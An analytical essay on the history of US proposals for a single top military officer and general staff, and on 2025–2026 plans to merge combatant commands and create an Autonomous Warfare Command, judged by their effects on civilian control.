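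That October the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have lifted the limit on the Joint Staff's size and put the Chairman between the Secretary of Defense and the combatant commanders. When the proposal came up again in 1984, a Marine officer attacked it in the *Washington Post* as a return to the Prussian model, and the Navy Secretary, John Lehman, agreed. T. N. Dupuy, a historian of the German General Staff, replied that no general staff had eroded civilian control in any country, which is hard to reconcile with the careers of Hindenburg and Ludendorff. Ike Skelton, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in to explain that the changes were modest, but the next contributor returned to the Prussian comparison.

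### Proposals for a single chief, 1942 to 1945

In 1903 Congress replaced the Army's commanding general, whose authority had overlapped with the Secretary of War's, with a chief of staff who supervised the Army on the Secretary's behalf. By the Second World War, Army officers took it for granted that one person should have the power to decide, and their planners wanted to extend the arrangement to all the services. The Navy was a looser collection of bureaus and communities, and its dominant tradition was hostile to giving one officer that power.

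The question of a general staff and a top officer hardly arose before the Second World War, when the War and Navy Departments each had a cabinet secretary and only the President stood above both. Once the United States was fighting, the two departments had to plan together, so in January 1942 President Roosevelt created the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the most senior officers.

Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, made the first proposal for something stronger on 28 January 1942. He suggested a Joint General Staff of Army and Navy officers under one chief. According to Wood, this chief would have answered directly to the President and issued directives to both departments. There was no defence secretary yet, so the President would have been the chief's only civilian superior.

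In May 1944 the Joint Chiefs set up a committee to study the matter, with a retired admiral, James Richardson, as its senior member. The committee interviewed 80 senior officers, most of them in the war theatres, including Eisenhower, MacArthur and Nimitz. In April 1945 it recommended a single department under a civilian secretary, with a Commander of the Armed Forces below him. Orders would pass from the secretary through the Commander to everyone else in uniform. The Commander would also serve as the President's chief of staff and advise him, so the same officer would run the war and report to the President on its progress.

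Richardson dissented from his own committee's report. He thought its plan was better in theory than any other but unacceptable in practice, because a single secretary and a single commander might badly damage a service they did not understand. He was worried about the Navy's future and did not predict a coup.

Lieutenant General J. Lawton Collins presented the War Department's own plan to the Senate on 30 October 1945. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, disliked both a single military commander and a large central staff, so Collins proposed a Chief of Staff of the Armed Forces with only a small staff to help him set general policy. Collins's description suggested that this officer would not control operations, but his chart implied otherwise by placing the officer between the secretary and everyone else, including the service heads and field commanders. The post would rotate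 among the services, and a different officer would advise the President.

In a message to Congress on 19 December 1945, President Truman followed the outline of the Collins Plan and asked for one department and one civilian secretary, with a single chief of staff under the secretary. The Army, Navy and Air Force would continue as branches, each with an assistant secretary and a military commander. The three commanders and the chief would together advise the secretary and the President. By April 1946, 11 of the 13 members of the Senate Military Affairs Committee supported a bill that let the chief issue directives in the President's or the secretary's name.

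### Civilian control and the interests of the services

The bill failed because the Navy and the Marine Corps fought it. Their witnesses warned that it endangered civilian control. Admiral Ernest King, who had succeeded Stark, told senators that a single commander might become a "man on horseback", a general who seizes power. He also said that nothing like the German staff had any place in America.

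Wood argues that this alarm was largely manufactured. Before the war ended, almost exactly half of the Navy officers whom Richardson's committee interviewed had favoured a single department. Admiral Chester Nimitz had strongly supported a top officer in December 1944. Eleven months later he testified against one and told the senators that they should judge any reform by its effect on American sea power. He also argued that a civilian secretary over all the services would reduce civilian control, because nobody would have elected him. In the meantime the Navy had come to expect that it would lose out to the Army in a merged department, and the Marines feared that the Army would have them abolished.

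In an October 1945 poll, 60 percent of respondents endorsed the Army's plan for unified command. Later witnesses recalled that Americans in the late 1940s, having just fought Germany, would not accept the idea. Wood's evidence casts doubt on that recollection, and his conclusion is somewhat more credible because he is a Marine criticising his own service's conduct.

He probably goes too far in treating the worry about civilian control as a pretext, since an admiral can have selfish reasons for making a sound argument. Marshall objected to a single commander and a large central staff even though he had no fear for the Army's survival. The Army also had an interest in the outcome, because its leaders expected that a single chief would tend to favour them. The dispute of 1945 is therefore better evidence of what the services wanted than of how a top officer would have affected civilian control.

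### The settlements of 1947, 1949 and 1958

In May 1946, Truman and the War Department dropped the proposal for a single military chief to get an agreement with the Navy. In the National Security Act of July 1947, Congress created a Secretary of Defense, a civilian who was at least nominally in charge of defence, but left the Army, Navy and new Air Force with their own departments. The Act also gave the Joint Chiefs a legal basis as a committee, without a Chairman.

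The committee was little help to the civilians it was supposed to advise. Dean Acheson, who became Secretary of State in 1949, complained that officials who asked it for guidance often got "only oracular utterances". In 1948 he had urged his fellow members of a commission on government reform to recommend a chief of staff with his own staff but no command functions. They preferred a chairman without a vote.

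In 1949 Congress created the post of Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with the top rank and the ban on command that still go with it, and turned the loose organisation of 1947 into the Department of Defense. According to Wood, Truman would have liked a top officer but settled for a proposal that could pass Congress.

In 1958 Congress argued about a top officer, although nobody had proposed one. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower asked for a stronger Chairman, a Joint Staff with no limit on its size, and some defence money that the Secretary could distribute himself. Members of Congress objected in speeches about Prussians and tsars. Their practical concern was that they would learn less and decide less if Eisenhower brought everything together under his Secretary, because they got much of their information from the separate services and controlled them through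 separate budgets. A historian quoted by Wood observed that the real dispute was over "which civilians would control".

The Act of 1958 was a compromise. Congress took the service departments out of the operational chain of command, so that orders ran from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commands. It kept the limit on the size of the Joint Staff but raised it to 400 officers. It also kept a rule that let the service chiefs bring their own recommendations to Congress, which Eisenhower called "legalized insubordination".

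The same law introduced the ban on an armed forces general staff, but it allowed the Joint Staff to work "along conventional staff lines". In Wood's terms, Congress permitted a functional staff but not a Prussian one. The ban does not seem to have bothered Eisenhower. John Hamre, writing for CSIS, recalls that Eisenhower had personally vetoed the idea of a general staff.

The new chain of command was soon less clear than Congress had intended. On the last day of 1958, the Secretary of Defense issued a directive under which operational orders would go "through the Joint Chiefs of Staff" to the commanders. Most officers took this to mean that the Joint Chiefs passed on orders without originating any. The doubt about who was in the chain lasted until 1986 and encouraged further proposals:

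- In 1960 a committee under Stuart Symington, advising President-elect Kennedy, wanted the combatant commanders to report directly to a renamed Chairman.
- In the same year, General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, proposed replacing the Joint Chiefs with a single Defense Chief of Staff and a separate advisory council.
- In 1970 a panel that President Nixon had appointed wanted one senior officer to take over the Joint Chiefs' role in operations.
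- In 1978 Richard Steadman, in a study for President Carter, recommended that the Secretary formally delegate to the Chairman the management of the combatant commanders.
- In 1982 Representative Newt Gingrich proposed a Chief of the Joint Staff, possibly with five stars, whose officers would not expect to return to their services.

### The bargain of 1986

In April 1980 American forces tried to rescue the hostages in Iran and failed. In *Executive Summary*, his introduction to an issue of the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Eliason (2026) credits General David Jones of the Air Force, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with starting the reform that followed. Jones publicly called for changes to the Joint Chiefs shortly before he retired in 1982, over the objections of several service chiefs, and kept lobbying Congress afterwards. Steadman later testified that the rescue mission had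 suffered because no central staff under a single commander had planned and controlled it.

Congress divided along service lines. According to Hamre's account for CSIS, the Army and Air Force leaned towards reform, while the Navy and Marine Corps leaned against it. Reform made little progress in the Senate while John Tower, a Navy reservist, chaired the Armed Services Committee. Barry Goldwater, a champion of the Air Force, succeeded him. In October 1985 the committee's staff published *Defense Organization*, a study with 91 recommendations, most of which the executive branch could carry out without a new law. A Pentagon spokesman answered that there was no need for "drastic, fundamental changes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

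One of the options in the study was a real general staff. The Chairman would select captains and majors, or their naval equivalents, from candidates whom the service chiefs had nominated. The chosen officers would stay in the general staff for the rest of their careers, apart from periods with field forces of their original service. The Chairman would control their promotions under the Secretary's authority. The committee's staff compared this with a milder option, a career track for joint work, and pointed to the power of promotion as one of only two fundamental differences between them. (The other was whether such specialists would fill all of the staff's posts or only half.)

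Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act the next year. Senator John McCain summarized it at a later hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *30 Years of Goldwater–Nichols Reform* (2016). The combatant commanders gained responsibility for planning and conducting operations and now reported directly to the Secretary. The service chiefs concentrated on providing forces. The Chairman took over the Joint Chiefs' collective role as the President's principal military adviser and gained a deputy and responsibility for the Joint Staff.

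Under the bargain, the Chairman became a much stronger adviser but stayed out of the chain of command. Congress also kept the 1958 ban on a general staff, though it borrowed part of the idea by changing officers' incentives. The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* (2016) explains that officers now had reason to care about cooperation between the services. An officer generally needed a joint assignment to become a general or admiral. But the services still decided on the promotion, so an officer on the Joint Staff had to consider how his own service would judge his work.

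### Arguments for and against a top officer

Supporters of a top officer, whose arguments Wood collects in an appendix, believe he would strengthen civilian control, because a Secretary with one officer responsible for the whole military would know whom to question and whom to dismiss. Opponents answer that this officer would be subordinate in name only, because in practice he would dominate any Secretary. The experience of other countries suggests that much depends on whether political leaders can do without him and can get a plan from somebody else. The dispute therefore cannot be settled by a general argument about top officers, because the answer depends on the exact powers of the office.

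In 1985 the Senate staff, quoted by Wood, made the more practical point that Secretaries could be short of both time and experience. A Chairman in the chain of command could handle routine operations and bring only the critical ones to the Secretary. The staff also saw the danger that the Secretary could lose contact with commanders in the field and that officers could go around him. This objection is hard to answer because somebody has to decide which operations are routine. A Chairman might treat a naval patrol near a disputed coast as routine, and the Secretary might first hear of it after a collision. Opponents of a top officer add that if the Secretary has too much to do, Congress should reform his office without transferring his power.

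Harold Brown, who had held that office under President Carter, disagreed. In 1983 he wrote that a single chief with a joint general staff was by far the best solution, because the Joint Chiefs avoided hard choices and settled for compromises. Each service chief on the committee also ran his own service, so he had reason to protect it. Brown thought a single chief would give civilians clearer advice and be easier to hold accountable for it.

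Defenders of the committee could point out that it had won the Second World War. The Senate Armed Services Committee's staff replied by quoting Lawrence Korb, who had written a book on the Joint Chiefs. Korb found that they had worked well as a planning body only for the European theatre, and only from mid-1943 to May 1944. Before then they could not agree on basic strategy, and afterwards Eisenhower's headquarters took the lead. In practice, the Navy ran the Pacific war. This is a strong reply to the defenders' argument, but it does not show that the Joint Chiefs needed a commander above them.

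To improve the advice without creating a general staff, the staff considered replacing the Joint Chiefs with a council of senior officers who had no service to run and would advise full time. Admiral James Holloway, a former head of the Navy, objected that this would separate responsibility from authority. The staff answered that the service chiefs were responsible only for raising and training forces, while the Secretary and the combatant commanders were responsible for using them. General W. Y. Smith of the Air Force argued that the chiefs would carry out decisions more readily if they had helped to make them, and the staff conceded that he had a point. He also predicted that officers who only advised would lose influence, as had happened to a committee of strategists that the Joint Chiefs once created. The staff thought this would depend on whether the President and the Secretary found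 the advice useful. In the end, Congress kept the service chiefs as members of the Joint Chiefs.

A top officer might also suppress dissent among the officers below him. The usual proposed remedy is to give other officers separate access to the Secretary and the President, or an advisory body of their own. Opponents say that such a body would either fall under the top officer's influence or be strong enough to defeat the purpose of having a top officer. The second objection seems wrong, because a service chief can tell the President that a plan is bad without having the power to block it. The first is stronger, because few officers will contradict someone who controls their next job.

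The two sides also disagree about how fast decisions have to be made. Supporters expect the next war to be quick and global, with no time for a committee. Opponents reply that nuclear weapons have their own system of command, and that other strategic decisions leave time to consult. Opponents also argue that commanding the whole military is too big a job for one person. Supporters answer that it must then be too big for the Secretary and the President as well. That is a fair reply about workload, but it leaves out that the President has so much power because people voted for him.

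### The hearings of 2015 and 2016

In November 2015 McCain's committee began to review the Goldwater-Nichols Act. It held 13 hearings, and four of its more than 50 witnesses proposed a top officer of some kind. Jim Thomas, a former Pentagon planner then at a think tank, told the senators that the act had "inadvertently undermined civilian control" (Thomas 2015, *Statement Before the Senate Armed Services Committee on Defense Reform*).

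Thomas reasoned that the Chairman has two bosses, the President and the Secretary, and that the President can dismiss the Secretary. He conceded that Secretaries and Chairmen usually got on well, but he was more worried about their staffs. Joint Staff officers saw their job mainly as helping the President's adviser, and only secondarily as helping the Secretary. The Secretary was supposed to oversee the combatant commands' war plans, but had no military advisers of his own to challenge those plans or draw up different ones. The Joint Staff could have done this but was reluctant to offer a second opinion. The department also tended to send two people to meetings with other agencies, one from each staff, and they sometimes disagreed.

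Thomas is persuasive about the shortage of alternative plans, but his claim about civilian control is too broad. The President is also a civilian, and a Chairman who can speak to him directly gives him a way to check what the Secretary says. The 1986 law may therefore have weakened the Secretary without weakening civilian control overall.

Thomas proposed a Chief of the General Staff who would report only to the Secretary and would no longer be the President's principal military adviser. He acknowledged that a general staff could concentrate too much power or bury options it disliked. As safeguards, he wanted a deputy from a different service, a requirement to present several courses of action, and protected ways for other commanders to dissent. He warned that adopting only some of his proposals could be worse than changing nothing.

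Wood compares his plan with the other three, which came from Michael Vickers, a former Pentagon intelligence official, and two retired four-star officers, General Norton Schwartz and Admiral James Stavridis.

| | Whom the top officer would direct | Would he still be the President's principal military adviser? | Would he have a general staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | The combatant commands and the services | No | Yes, with officers who stay for the rest of their careers |
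| Vickers | Not specified | Yes | Yes, with officers who spend most of their remaining careers there |
| Schwartz | The combatant commands | Yes | No |
| Stavridis | The combatant commands | Yes | Yes, with officers who stay more or less permanently |

Hamre, who had worked on the 1985 study as a young committee staffer, wanted to keep the Chairman out of the chain of command. At the time, he had regarded the talk of a German general staff as a negotiating tactic, but by 2016, after serving as Deputy Secretary of Defense, he had changed his mind. He wrote for CSIS that the senators of 1986 had understood how much political power a military organisation can build up. Service chiefs outlast administrations, form close ties with members of Congress, and can expand a base in a helpful member's district. A Chairman with command authority and his own staff could become even more powerful, and Hamre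 thought Congress had grown weaker and more partisan since 1986.

Wood's complaint that Hamre condemned four quite different plans at once is partly fair. Hamre's argument that a commander cannot give the President objective advice applies to what Schwartz and Stavridis proposed, but Thomas had already answered it by removing the commander's advisory role. Hamre's point about political power applies to all four plans, and most strongly to Thomas's, under which the chief would also direct the services.

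At a House hearing reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hamre, fellow former Pentagon official Dov Zakheim, and General Carter Ham, a retired combatant commander, all opposed putting the Chairman in the chain of command. But they wanted to strengthen him as an independent adviser with a fixed four-year term. Zakheim also suggested merging Northern and Southern Command, as the administration now plans to do.

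The Secretary of Defense, Ash Carter, took a middle position. In April 2016 he said that the Chairman should help to "synchronize resources globally" and advise on current operations as well as future plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Senate's version of the defence bill for 2017 went a little further. It would have let the Secretary delegate to the Chairman some authority to move scarce forces around the world for short periods, within the Secretary's guidance and the national defence strategy.

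The Senate's provision would have let the Secretary authorise the Chairman to settle competing requests for forces, such as when the commanders in Europe and the Middle East both want the same missile-defence battery for a month. House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision. The final law made the Chairman responsible for advising the Secretary on the transfer of forces between commands, so he can recommend where the battery should go, but the Secretary has to decide.

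### Whether the Chairman became a top officer anyway

Wood suspects that because politicians found it too awkward to discuss a top officer openly, they kept adding to the Chairman's duties and unintentionally gave him much of a top officer's role. Taylor gave a similar warning in 1960, two years before he became Chairman, when he described the Chairman's influence as "concealed power unaccompanied by public responsibility". In 2015 Stavridis, who had led two combatant commands, testified that the system already worked largely as though the Chairman were in the chain of command.

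The Chairman has become more influential since 1949. General Joseph Dunford, who held the post from 2015 to 2019, was the first to be responsible for weighing military demands across the world. Mara Karlin, who later became a senior Pentagon official, said that Dunford felt he had to consolidate power because the existing role was too weak.

But other witnesses at the same hearings described a much weaker Chairman than Stavridis did. Schwartz, who had sat on the Joint Chiefs, said the Chairman's informal supervision of the commanders was not enough. Thomas said the Chairman could not decide between competing commands and had to rely on his power to call people together. James Locher, who had directed the 1985 study, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Joint Staff usually fell back on consensus. These witnesses wanted reform, so they had a reason to stress the Chairman's weakness.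 Stavridis had a reason to stress the Chairman's strength, since it made his own proposal look like a small change.

Both descriptions can be true because they concern different powers. The Chairman has great influence over what the President and the Secretary hear, but much less ability to settle a dispute between two four-star commanders when neither will give way. Wood's description therefore fits the Chairman's role as an adviser better than his role in operations.

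The causal part of Wood's claim is weaker. The United States took on more commitments abroad after 1945, and any President would have wanted more help coordinating them. That need could explain both the repeated proposals for a top officer and the Chairman's growing influence, even if Congress had debated the subject without embarrassment. Congress also considered the question more directly than Wood's account suggests. In 1986 and again in 2016, it heard the case for putting the Chairman in the chain of command and chose to make him a stronger adviser instead.

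Because the Chairman is still outside the chain of command, a combatant commander who disagrees with him can take the matter to the Secretary, and has no duty to obey the Chairman until the Secretary decides. If a top officer were in the chain, the commander would have to carry out a lawful order first and complain to the Secretary afterwards.

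## What civilian leaders gain and lose when commands are merged

Merging commands removes some of the officers who can take a disagreement straight to the Secretary of Defense. How much civilian leaders lose depends on what those officers would have told him and whether he would have acted on it. Feaver's model of monitoring and punishment helps separate these two questions.

### Detection and punishment

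Suppose an officer would gain g by departing from his instructions. He might want to run an operation his own way, or to exaggerate the cost of an option he dislikes, which Feaver also counts as a departure. Civilians find out with probability d, and if they do, the punishment costs him p. He departs from his instructions when

g > d × p

In Feaver's full game, civilians also decide how closely to watch and whether punishment is worth the trouble, but this inequality covers the part that a merger changes.

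Suppose, for illustration, that four headquarters can each see the same problem, and each independently has a 0.3 probability of revealing it to the Secretary. The chance that none of them reveals it is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so d = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. If a merger leaves only one channel, d falls to 0.3. An officer who would gain 5 by departing from his instructions and lose 10 if caught faces an expected penalty of 7.6 before the merger, so he follows them. After the merger the expected penalty is 3, so he departs from them. To deter him as well as before, the merged command would have to be about two and a half times as likely to reveal the problem as each of the old ones, or the penalty would have to be about two and a half times as large.

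In practice, four regional commanders rarely have first-hand knowledge of the same event. The general in charge of Europe may know little about how a strike near Yemen went. The example better fits problems that cross regional boundaries, such as a shortage of air-defence missiles that several commands use. For a problem in a single region, the Secretary's other sources are mostly the services, the intelligence agencies and the press, which a merger leaves in place.

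Mergers can also demote headquarters without closing them. If three commanders keep their posts under a new superior, the probability that at least one of them reports the problem to him is 0.66, on the same assumptions. The Secretary then depends heavily on the superior's candour. If the superior passes on everything he hears, the Secretary loses nothing. If he passes on half of it, d is 0.33, hardly better than with a single channel.

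### Shared data, limited time and blame

Separate headquarters add less if they share data. If all four rely on the same satellite picture or software summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, four channels provide no more information than one, and merging them does not reduce detection. If they depend on a common source half the time, d is about 0.53. A defence ministry that puts every command on the same AI system may therefore already have lost some of the benefit of keeping the commands separate.

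Merging commands could improve civilian control because the Secretary has limited time to listen. If he divides his attention among four commanders, each might have only a 0.1 chance of getting a problem across to him. Assuming these chances are independent, the chance that at least one commander succeeds is about 0.34. A single commander with the Secretary's full attention might have a 0.4 chance.

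A merger can also give civilians an advantage by leaving a commander with no peers to share the blame. When an operation that involved four commanders fails, each can blame the other three. If each expects to bear only a quarter of the penalty p, his expected penalty is 0.76 × p/4, or 0.19p. A sole commander's is 0.3p, so he has more to fear even though civilians are less likely to catch him. This advantage disappears if he becomes too valuable to dismiss, as Hindenburg did, because p is then close to zero however much the civilians know.

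Heavy punishment can also make detection harder. By December 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had fired or forced out more than 20 senior officers and threatened others with polygraph tests over leaks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plan calls for major power shifts within U.S. military*. An officer who has watched this has good reason not to defy Hegseth, but may also have good reason not to tell him that a favoured plan is failing. Raising p therefore helps civilians only if officers believe they can safely report bad news.

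### The plans of December 2025

Hegseth wanted to consolidate the combatant commands. The plan that senior officers preferred would have reduced them from eleven to eight, placing Central, European and Africa Commands under a new International Command, and Northern and Southern Commands under an Americas Command. The Joint Staff prepared the plan under the Chairman, General Dan Caine, after Hegseth asked for better ways to command and control troops. The Philadelphia Inquirer relied on anonymous sources who spoke before Caine had briefed Hegseth, and Hegseth's office would not discuss what it called "rumored internal discussions".

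The planners looked at about two dozen other concepts. Several would have gone further.

| Plan | What would change | Combatant commanders directly under the Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred plan | Five regional commands move under two new ones | Eight |
| Global Command | Special Operations, Space and Cyber Commands also lose their separate standing | Six |
| Operational and Support Commands | One officer directs all the major regional commands, and another directs the rest | Two |
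| Joint Task Force War | A Pentagon headquarters plans in peacetime and can control forces anywhere in a conflict | Not reported |

The case for the preferred plan rested on speed. A senior defence official told the newspaper that the military had seen "decay" in how it commanded and controlled troops, and that fewer headquarters would decide and adapt faster. For example, if Central Command and European Command want the same destroyer, two four-star officers have to argue it out and the Secretary has to choose. An International Command could settle it internally.

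That would save the Secretary time but take a decision away from him, since only he can now approve transfers between combatant commands. Inside a single command, the commander could presumably move the destroyer himself, which would give him part of a power that Congress refused to give the Chairman in 2016. The Secretary might also never learn that his commanders had disagreed, and their disagreement may be his best evidence that Europe will be short of ships.

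Chuck Hagel, Secretary of Defense under President Obama, told the newspaper that separate commands can head off problems before they grow, and that merging too many loses some of that ability. His point is about military performance as well as civilian control. A commander responsible for the Baltic, the Sahel and the Persian Gulf has to decide which to neglect, and the officers handling the neglected region will have no direct line to the Secretary.

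The plan for an Operational Command has the same drawback on a larger scale. One officer would stand between the Secretary and every regional war, much like the top officer that earlier reformers wanted. The head of Support Command would be a partial check on this officer, because large forces need its transport and satellites to move far. He would therefore notice a large deployment, but he would know little about whether the operation was wise.

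As a peacetime planning staff in the Pentagon, Joint Task Force War could have helped civilian leaders by giving the Secretary a second war plan to compare with the regional commander's. But once it took over the war, it would be defending its own plan. One official who considered the task force said it didn't "test well" in exercises because even very good officers in Washington lack a feel for a distant region. Another thought it confusing for a regional commander to prepare for a war and then hand it to somebody else. The planners also discussed using the task force to let the Chairman command forces, an idea that two officials called murky. The senior official thought the task force was unlikely to be adopted.

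### What Congress has done about the mergers

Members of the Republican-controlled armed services committees were annoyed that the Pentagon had told them so little. In the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2026, they demanded a detailed blueprint of the realignment, covering its costs and its effect on alliances. The bill barred the Pentagon from spending money on the change until at least 60 days after it had delivered these documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer described this condition after the House had passed the bill, which the House Armed Services Committee now refers to as Public Law 119-60. Such a condition gives Congress time and information but not a veto, because the administration can go ahead after the 60 days unless Congress passes another law.

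The administration still plans to merge Northern and Southern Command, but apparently it had not reduced the number of commands by the end of September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston 2026, Defense One) described a proposed new headquarters as the military's twelfth combatant command, which implies that the other eleven still existed. Because the Unified Command Plan is classified, the President could approve a change some time before the public hears of it.

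The Senate Armed Services Committee has since proposed a stronger restriction. Its bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the regional commands into law. The Congressional Research Service counted five commands, but the text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) covers six: Africa, Central, European, Northern, Southern and Indo-Pacific Commands. The President "shall establish" each one under a four-star officer, who would have authority over all planning and operations in that region. An International Command or an Americas Command would be very hard to reconcile with these requirements.

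The restriction has a gap because the Secretary would still approve which forces each command receives. An administration could keep all six headquarters but leave some with almost no forces. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate committee's position on the regional commands fits that reading, since it wants to preserve several direct reporting lines to the Secretary, who would like fewer.

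### The Senate's proposal for a robotic command

In the same bill, the committee offered the administration an additional command. Each service had developed drones and other unmanned systems for its own purposes, and the Pentagon had struggled to bring these efforts together. In 2025 it converted Replicator, a Biden-era programme for fielding such systems, into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), committee staff thought Replicator had bought equipment without working out how to turn it into trained units that commanders could use.

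Lawmakers proposed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star officer. It would be the first new combatant command since the Pentagon re-established Space Command in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. A staff member told reporters that the command would bring the work together, move fast, and hand the job of preparing units to the services "sometime in the future". Section 917 of the bill doesn't require that handover or set a date for it.

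Under section 917 the President "may establish" the command, whereas he would have to keep the regional ones. The Senate Armed Services Committee accordingly describes the section in its summary as permission. If he did establish it, these would be its main powers and limits:

- It would train units, write doctrine and set common standards for robotic and autonomous systems. Space systems, autonomous cyber capabilities and nuclear command and control would stay outside its responsibilities.
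- It could not command forces in another combatant command's area unless that commander transferred them or the Secretary specifically ordered it.
- The Secretary could let it buy small quantities of equipment for experiments and early use, with a ceiling of $20 million per contract. It could also buy from catalogues in which a military department had already agreed prices, and the ceiling does not apply to those purchases.
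- It would judge whether most autonomous systems work well enough for use in the field.
- It would have its own category in the defence budget, and the Secretary would report to Congress on it every year for about six years.

The separate budget category would especially help Congress, because lawmakers could see the whole sum in one place and cut it, which they cannot easily do for most combatant commands.

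### Hegseth's announcement

On 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that it would have "service-like authorities". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains that such a command would have power over people, money and purchasing as well as directing forces. Its portfolio would include drones, AI, and command and control systems, so it could buy some of the software that other commanders use to give orders.

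Hegseth seems to want the command to have a much larger purchasing role than the Senate committee does. At a panel on 14 October, he said it would become the department's main purchaser of autonomous technology, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*. A ceiling of $20 million per contract would make that difficult unless most purchases went through the catalogues.

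The preparatory work is called Project Agincourt. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, runs it while on leave from directing the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. His deputy is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth, so the project is under close civilian direction for now.

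Hegseth wants to change that. He said in the speech that civilian leaders can supply direction and urgency, but "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures". He is probably right about how to make a reform last. The next Secretary could close a small office like Project Agincourt with a memo, but would find it much harder to close a four-star command with its own budget, career paths and a branch in every service. That permanence also limits future civilian leaders, who may have good reasons to want something else.

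In the same speech he announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare due to report in January 2027. Its leaders are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, who in 1982 proposed a more powerful head of the Joint Staff. They could give Hegseth advice from outside the military. But Musk founded SpaceX and Luckey founded the weapons maker Anduril, and both companies sell to the Pentagon, so both men have a business interest in their advice about what it lacks.

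### Speed and duplication

Supporters of the new command point to Ukraine. Hegseth said at Quantico that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the superiority of one type of drone. If an enemy learns to jam a drone's radio link, the unit losing drones has to tell the engineers, the engineers have to change the design, and someone with a budget has to buy the new version before the enemy adapts again. If the users belong to a combatant command and the buyers to a service, each step crosses an organisational boundary. A single headquarters could remove several of those boundaries.

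Mark Cancian, a senior adviser at the think tank CSIS, doubted that a combatant command was the right tool. Such commands normally operate forces, he told Defense One, as quoted by The Daily Beast, and one built around purchasing would need a wide range of new powers. He preferred something like the Missile Defense Agency, which has a three-star head and its own large budget. The agency develops systems and hands them to the services.

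At least one precedent supports Hegseth. Special Operations Command has bought specialised equipment for its own forces since the late 1980s. But those forces are a fairly distinct community, while drones are spreading through every kind of unit. Cancian thought it would be "a very bad idea" for a distant, central headquarters to take over drone operations for all the services. For example, the Air Force and Navy are developing semi-autonomous aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, and pilots would have a serious problem if a different four-star officer commanded their escort drones.

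Critics can also point to the many organisations that already work in this field, including the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Defense Innovation Unit and a task force against enemy drones. Southern Command recently set up an autonomous warfare branch. Myers (2026), in *Army’s new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*, reported on 9 October that the Army has its own new command to speed up purchases of autonomous systems. Five days later, Hegseth said that each service would also create a component of the new combatant command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

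This clutter would be a persuasive argument for a single command if the new headquarters replaced the old ones, but nobody has yet explained which of them will close or how the new one will work with the services' own programmes. If they all stay open, a company with a new drone will have to deal with one more office.

John Ferrari, a retired major general at the American Enterprise Institute, said none of the officials on the October panel knew how to build such a command, and that they didn't need to. They had set the direction and would tell a commander to build it. This is how Huntington's division of labour is supposed to work. But the design includes questions no commander should settle alone, such as who checks his purchases.

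### Buying, testing and directing in one headquarters

At present, the people who buy a weapon and the people who use it have somewhat opposed interests, which helps civilian leaders. If an Army drone keeps losing contact with its operators in the Middle East, Central Command has good reason to complain, and the Army has reason to find out whether Central Command's troops misused it. The Secretary can then compare their accounts.

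A commander who both bought the drone and directs it has a strong reason to fix a bad purchase quickly, because he suffers from it. He also has a reason to keep it quiet, because the failure is his own. In the model, his gain from concealment rises and the number of independent channels falls.

Section 917 would add testing to his duties. He would help define what autonomous systems must do, buy some of them, decide whether they were effective and suitable, and issue "independent reports" on them. It is hard to see how those reports would be independent. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian who reports to the Secretary and Congress, would still oversee the programmes on his own list. But that list tends to consist of large, expensive programmes, and many cheap drones would probably not be on it.

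These purchases also affect human control, because the buyer decides whether a drone has a recall command, what it does when it loses its radio link, and how many drones one operator supervises. If the Secretary cancels an attack that is already under way, his order can reach only drones designed to receive it. Civilians who want to be able to stop such weapons need to take part when the military writes the requirements, possibly years before the first launch.

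The Senate committee tried to separate procurement from command by leaving regional commanders in charge of operations. The new command would still have some influence in their regions, because it would set up and fund a subordinate command under each regional commander. An officer in the European branch would take operational orders from European Command but depend on the new command for equipment and money. German staff officers in the field were in a similar position, since they advised one general but depended on Berlin for their careers. The resemblance is loose because the American services would still run their own officers' careers. A regional commander might still wonder whether his drone officers were giving him their own advice or the new command's.

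The Secretary could also order the new command to take direct control of forces in a region. A civilian would still make that decision, but section 917 would not require him to notify Congress of it.

In another part of the same bill, the committee gave a civilian adviser the job of supervising how the department organises, trains and equips military cyber forces. The adviser would also review those forces' proposed budgets, and the Secretary would have to tell Congress about any that the adviser had not certified as adequate. Section 917 creates no comparable civilian post for robotic systems, so the Secretary would be the only civilian specifically assigned to oversee the commander, while also running the rest of the department.

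The rules for autonomous weapons are changing at the same time. The Cipher Brief reported in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* that Senator Joni Ernst asked at a hearing in May whether the Pentagon's policy on these weapons was keeping up with the growth of the Autonomous Warfare Group. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and would probably change more often in future.

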